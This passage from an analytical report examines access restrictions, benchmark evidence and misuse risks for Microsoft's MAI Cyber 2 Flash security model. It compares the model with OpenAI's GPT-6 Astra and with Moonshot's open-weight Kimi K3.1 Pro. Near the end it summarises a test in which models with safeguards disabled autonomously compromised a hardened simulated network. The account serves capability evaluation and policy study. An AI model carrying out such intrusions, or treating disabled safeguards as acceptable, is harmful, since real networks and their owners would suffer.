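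Agents failed mainly because they never reached the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six interactions away. A larger context window might help an agent keep track of where it has been, but the agent would still have to decide where to look.

Microsoft's model also leads by too little to mean much, at two points. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 110, so Microsoft must have averaged several attempts or used only part of the benchmark. The scores would fit five attempts at all 110 tasks, with 222 successes against 211, or a single attempt at 99 tasks, with 40 against 38. Either way, the gap is about two vulnerabilities per attempt. For a single attempt, the standard error of the difference would be almost seven points.

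Results also vary a lot between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 different vulnerabilities over its three attempts at the lowest level, but only 17 of them more than once.

This benchmark is less relevant to MDASH, which reads source code, than to Perception's Red agents.

### Other evidence and the missing rival

One customer, the technology company Insight Enterprises, reported that MAI Cyber 2 Flash was 20% more token-efficient than several older rival models. If that means 20% more work per token, the same job would take about 17% fewer tokens, which would be useful but small next to the difference in list price. The comparison doesn't show how the model would fare against current models, and Insight has a commercial interest in Microsoft's products, which it sells and installs.

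Outside testers can't easily check Microsoft's figures while the model runs only inside the company's own products. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), an independent ranking of agents on 100 private web exercises, listed no Microsoft model on 25 November. Agents must complete all four stages of the exercises.

The ranking supports the idea that a cheap model can compete with a large one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 exercises, one fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5. But Claude Haiku 5.5, another small model, solved none, so a cheap model won't necessarily do well on a specialised test.

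A public result on CyberGym-E2E would be more directly useful. *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the research centre Berkeley RDI, describes a public observatory that measures AI systems on this and other security benchmarks. If the observatory's researchers ran both models under the same conditions, they could settle the questions about the harness and the budget.

There is more outside evidence on GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested it on attacks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route. Astra did substantially better than Irregular's comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but it solved none in the top category, "Elite". Without a similar test of MAI Cyber 2 Flash, parity on CyberGym-E2E is weak evidence that the two would be equally good at such open-ended work.

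Microsoft has promised a comparison with GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newer security model, in the coming weeks. So far it has reported scores for a general-purpose rival on one benchmark and an older security model on the other. General-purpose models may refuse security tasks that they consider dangerous. In the network half of Liu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped in 12 trials for safety reasons. If GPT-6 Astra refused six of the 813 CyberGym-E2E tasks that it could have solved, those refusals would account for Microsoft's entire lead. As a security model, GPT-6 Cyber would probably refuse fewer tasks and be harder to beat.

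## Who can use MAI Cyber 2 Flash, and why access is limited

MAI Cyber 2 Flash has list prices but no general API that would let developers connect it to their own software. According to TrustList, Microsoft is bringing it exclusively to its own security products, including MDASH. From mid-December 2026, it will automatically replace the existing model in MDASH's MAI profile, the configuration that uses Microsoft's in-house security model, but only for "eligible customers".

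Microsoft restricted the previous model because criminals could misuse it, and probably restricted the new one for the same reason. Even approved customers can use the new model only inside Microsoft's products. The risk of misuse does not fully explain this limit, which also helps Microsoft sell those products.

### Who is eligible

TrustList doesn't define "eligible". The best guide is MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which Microsoft offered only to MDASH customers that had passed a review. If the same rule applies in December, eligible customers will be those that have passed the review and use the MAI profile.

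Suppose the company that makes the appointment software joined in August and chose that profile. Its first scan after the change would use the new model automatically. This is convenient, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because a new finding could be a flaw that a programmer introduced last week or one that the old model had overlooked for years. The company would also have a reason to rescan its older code. TrustList mentions no option to postpone the change.

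Microsoft has widened access to MDASH and its models in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Offer | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Limited private preview of MDASH | A small set of customers |
| 2 June | Expanded preview of MDASH | "Eligible organizations", through their account representatives |
| 27 July | Private preview of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH | MDASH customers approved by Microsoft |
| 8 September | Preview of MDASH in Azure Government | Selected US government customers and authorised partners |
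| Mid-December (planned) | MAI Cyber 2 Flash in the MAI profile | Eligible customers |

At the end of June, Microsoft (2026) was still inviting customers to sign up for the private preview. MeriTalk reports that Microsoft brought the scanner to its separate cloud for US public bodies in September. Microsoft told agencies that the scanner could help them find weaknesses in critical software and in components from suppliers. The September offer was for the scanner, so these agencies won't necessarily also get MAI Cyber 2 Flash in December.

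#### The reported November preview

The Paypers (2026), a trade publication on payments, gives 3 November as the start of a preview of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and Perception. This is probably a mistake, because Microsoft said in July that Perception's public preview would start on 3 August, and the private preview of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash began when the model launched. Even if the November date is right, it concerns the older model and does not establish any terms for MAI Cyber 2 Flash.

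### The terms of use

Microsoft AI's model card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash lists three sets of rules that apply on top of the customer's agreement for MDASH: a code of conduct for enterprise AI services, the product terms for Microsoft's Foundry cloud service and the supplemental terms for Azure previews. The preview terms also mention a "Limited Access" category of AI services, which has its own terms. Microsoft restricts access to the model, but the model card doesn't list the Limited Access terms, so it is unclear whether the model formally belongs to that category.

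Microsoft monitors use through additional guardrails in MDASH, and users can report abuse to its security response centre.

The card describes a review of the customer but does not mention requiring proof that the customer owns the code it scans or has permission to scan it. Such a requirement would be difficult to write. The appointment software probably contains dozens of open-source components that its maker did not write but has good reason to check. Microsoft's FORGE Lab scanned the Linux kernel as an outsider. If customers could scan only code they owned, they would have to leave out much of what their products depend on.

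Without any rule, however, a customer could learn of serious flaws in software that thousands of other organisations use. How the customer handles that knowledge matters more than who owns the code. People who find such flaws usually tell the maintainers privately, but the card does not require this. Microsoft may address the issue in its individual agreements.

Several other parts of the December rollout are unannounced:

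- **Other products.** MDASH is the only product that TrustList names. Perception is a likely candidate, because Microsoft planned in July to use the first model there for more kinds of work, and the new one can investigate threats.
- **GitHub.** Microsoft's engineers already see MDASH findings in GitHub, but that does not mean the model will be part of the security tools GitHub offers its users. Those tools would be an obvious way to reach open-source projects.
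- **Customer prices.** The published token prices served only for Microsoft's cost comparison.

### Microsoft's stated reason

Microsoft restricts MAI-Cyber-1-Flash because of the "dual-use nature of advanced cybersecurity capabilities", according to the model card. These capabilities help criminals as well as defenders.

That statement dates from July and concerns the older model. It plausibly applies to MAI Cyber 2 Flash too, since the new model does similar work and is probably more capable. But this is an inference, and Microsoft may have had additional reasons in November.

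The July explanation does not include the surge in vulnerabilities found by AI as a reason for limiting access, although the surge and the limited offer came in the same autumn. The surge could also be a reason to widen access, because organisations with more flaws to deal with have more need of a cheap tool for finding and fixing them.

### Misuse, a gradual rollout or business

The danger of misuse explains why Microsoft approves customers one by one, but not why an approved customer can't connect the model to its own tools. Anthropic vetted the members of Project Glasswing and then charged them for Mythos Preview by the token, and Microsoft could do the same.

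Safety is one argument for going further. A user with direct access to a model can ask it anything, which leaves the safeguards to block dangerous requests. MDASH limits the user to a narrower task in a sealed environment that keeps records. Suleyman and Gallot also mention role-based controls, which let a customer give its employees different permissions. The appointment company might let all its programmers read findings about their own code but let only its head of security start a scan.

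However, the first model on its own scored zero on a benchmark for generating exploits. MDASH, with its larger models and its agents for proving flaws, was probably more powerful, but Microsoft didn't mention misuse when it restricted access to MDASH in May. So Microsoft had another reason for at least some of the limits.

That other reason may have been that the product was new. Microsoft started with its own engineers and a few customers in May, as is common when testing business software. The partner companies also treated MDASH as unfinished. On Microsoft's *MDASH Engaged Partners* page, Accenture calls the early signals compelling but describes the system as "still emerging". A harness that builds and runs customers' programs has to work with many unusual set-ups, and a small preview lets the developers fix problems before they affect hundreds of organisations.

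A gradual rollout explains the pace and may explain the vague word "eligible", but it explains the model's exclusivity less well. A company that restricted a model only until it was ready would normally announce wider access later, but TrustList describes no plan for a general API. Microsoft AI also advertised in July that leading Fortune 500 companies had already deployed MDASH, which makes the product sound less like an experiment.

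Exclusivity makes more sense as a business decision. A customer that wants the cheap model has to use Microsoft's security products, and a rival security company can't build a competing scanner on it. At list prices, a run would bring in about 30 cents, so a thousand runs would bring in only about $300. Microsoft may well earn more by selling scan results than by selling tokens.

Outside observers noticed the commercial side from the start. *Microsoft launches MAI-Cyber-1-Flash security model, Project Perception*, from the analyst firm Constellation Research, says that defending against AI attacks "can also be a nice business" and notes that the July launch came days after Google Cloud rolled out CodeMender, its own system for repairing code. iTnews' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding and cyber security* presents the models as a challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI.

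Microsoft would probably answer that the model works best inside MDASH, because the company designed the two together. Microsoft also promised in its July announcement that customers would benefit from advances in AI "without being tied to any single model". MDASH allows this, since Microsoft can swap the models inside it, but a customer that comes to rely on MAI Cyber 2 Flash would be tied to Microsoft's harness.

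Microsoft's safety and business reasons for limiting access are hard to separate because it sells the controls as part of the product. In June, Microsoft wrote that security teams wanted to "safely harness" the power of models that can find and exploit vulnerabilities, and offered MDASH as its response. The July product page has the heading "Trust is the product". If customers pay for a controlled environment, Microsoft has a commercial reason to restrict the model even where the danger is small. The danger can still be real, and the vetting would be sensible for a model of this kind regardless of who profited from it.

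### Other ways to limit misuse

OpenAI also restricts its security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers. Both companies keep their models on machines they control, so they can end a customer's access if that customer misuses the model.

The Chinese company Moonshot could not rely on this for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer can't take it back. Moonshot therefore removed cyberattack material from the training data before release. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports how this affected the model's score on a hacking test.

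| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the material removed | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Without the removal, the improvement would have been 57.5 points, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of it.

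One likely explanation is that much of the skill comes from general ability in programming and reasoning. Anthropic explained Mythos Preview's security skill the same way. If this explanation is right, a developer can't remove most of a strong coding model's hacking ability by leaving texts about hacking out of its training data. Removing it would mean making the model worse at programming, which few developers would accept.

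Moonshot's method also affects everyone who uses the model, so a volunteer who wants to test whether a flaw in their own project is serious loses the same ability as a criminal. Microsoft can keep that ability in MAI Cyber 2 Flash and choose who can use it, but then the volunteer may get no access. Microsoft partly combines the two methods, since it also trained the first model to avoid offensive tasks.

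### Time to patch and a record of users

In *Beyond the benchmark*, Microsoft describes a vulnerability as a race between defenders trying to find it and attackers hoping to find it first. The main argument for restricting release is that it gives defenders a head start.

The value of the head start depends on how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If MAI Cyber 2 Flash was at the frontier when Microsoft announced it, a comparable open-weight model might appear between mid-May and mid-June 2027. Since customers get the model only in mid-December, their head start would be five to six months.

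Fixing flaws could take up most of that time. Suppose a scan finds a flaw on 15 December, the software's maker takes the customary 90 days to publish a patch, and organisations then need 30 to 60 days to install it. Most of them would finish between mid-April and mid-May, just before the open-weight model arrived. For a flaw found after mid-February, even the fastest version of this process would finish too late.

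Restricting access is more useful for cloud services and for companies that scan their own code before release, because neither has to wait for customers to install a patch. It therefore helps approved companies protect new software more than it helps everyone protect old software.

The estimate may already be out of date. Epoch AI published it on 16 October, a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading open-weight model on a general index on 3 December, but that index does not measure security skill. The average lag also may not apply to every model, and a small specialised model may be easier to match than a large general one.

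The low cost of MAI Cyber 2 Flash gives Microsoft another reason for caution. A criminal paying $75 a run would choose targets carefully. At 30 cents a run, the same person could search a thousand programs for $300, including small ones that attackers would otherwise have ignored. Obscurity has so far partly protected programs like the appointment software.

Restricting access also makes users traceable, because Microsoft knows which organisations it has approved and records what they do in MDASH. If someone exploited a flaw soon after an approved customer had scanned for it, investigators would have records to check. This should discourage misuse by employees but can't rule it out. Developers have no such records for an open-weight model run on someone else's machines.

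A controlled system must also protect its results, because a list of proven, unpatched flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker. This is a good reason for Microsoft to keep each customer's data separate. Microsoft has more of these lists to protect as more customers use MDASH.

### Small organisations and volunteer maintainers

Organisations that already have an account representative at Microsoft can get into MDASH most easily. The users Microsoft has publicised include Fortune 500 companies, government agencies and partners such as Accenture. These organisations also tend to have their own security staff.

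The maker of the appointment software may have four programmers and no account representative, and a volunteer who maintains an open-source library in the evenings may have no employer for Microsoft to review. Either could afford a model that costs 30 cents a run. That price makes misuse cheap, but it would also help the people with the least money for security.

Microsoft could restrict access without limiting it to large companies. Project Glasswing included organisations that maintain open-source software, and Microsoft could approve maintainers in a similar way, for instance by checking that a person has the right to change a project's code. That would be slower than reviewing one large company with thousands of employees, but a widely used library may run inside many such companies.

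Volunteers can still benefit if an approved customer scans their library and sends them a good report. But they don't control when reports arrive or how many they get, which is already a problem for the Linux kernel's maintainers. A maintainer could use a tool like MDASH to check incoming reports, look for duplicates and test repairs, but those without access have to do this work by hand.

Wider access would not remove the shortage of people. Someone must still judge whether a patch breaks anything, and a volunteer with a new scanner might just get a longer list of problems. Maintainers would benefit most if they used the model to validate and repair flaws they already knew about, rather than to search for more.

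### Similar skill in general-purpose models

Restricting one model does little if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. By Microsoft's own figures, GPT-6 Astra performs about as well as MAI Cyber 2 Flash on CyberGym-E2E. GPT-6 Astra costs far more on Azure and comes with OpenAI's safeguards, but it is generally available.

The British AI Security Institute has tested how far that skill extends. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute had hardened against attack, without planting a way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research to do so. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

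The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. In April, Mythos Preview had taken over the institute's smaller, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts. The progress in eight months is large even if the two tests aren't directly comparable.

Three conditions made the December test easier than a real attack:

- The institute switched off the models' safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.
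- Nobody was defending the network. A real security team might notice the intrusion and shut it down.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

The third condition makes it uncertain how often the models would have succeeded from the planned starting point. The institute still considers the result consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models' cyber ability as "Critical".

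The test concerns attacks on a running network, which Microsoft did not build MAI Cyber 2 Flash to carry out. MAI Cyber 2 Flash's performance on such a network is unknown, and the first model's scores of zero on exploit generation are a reason not to assume that it would match Astra. Keeping it inside MDASH may still stop criminals from getting a very cheap way to search for flaws. But for a criminal trying to break into a company, the safeguards on general-purpose models such as Astra would probably be a bigger obstacle than Microsoft's list of approved customers.
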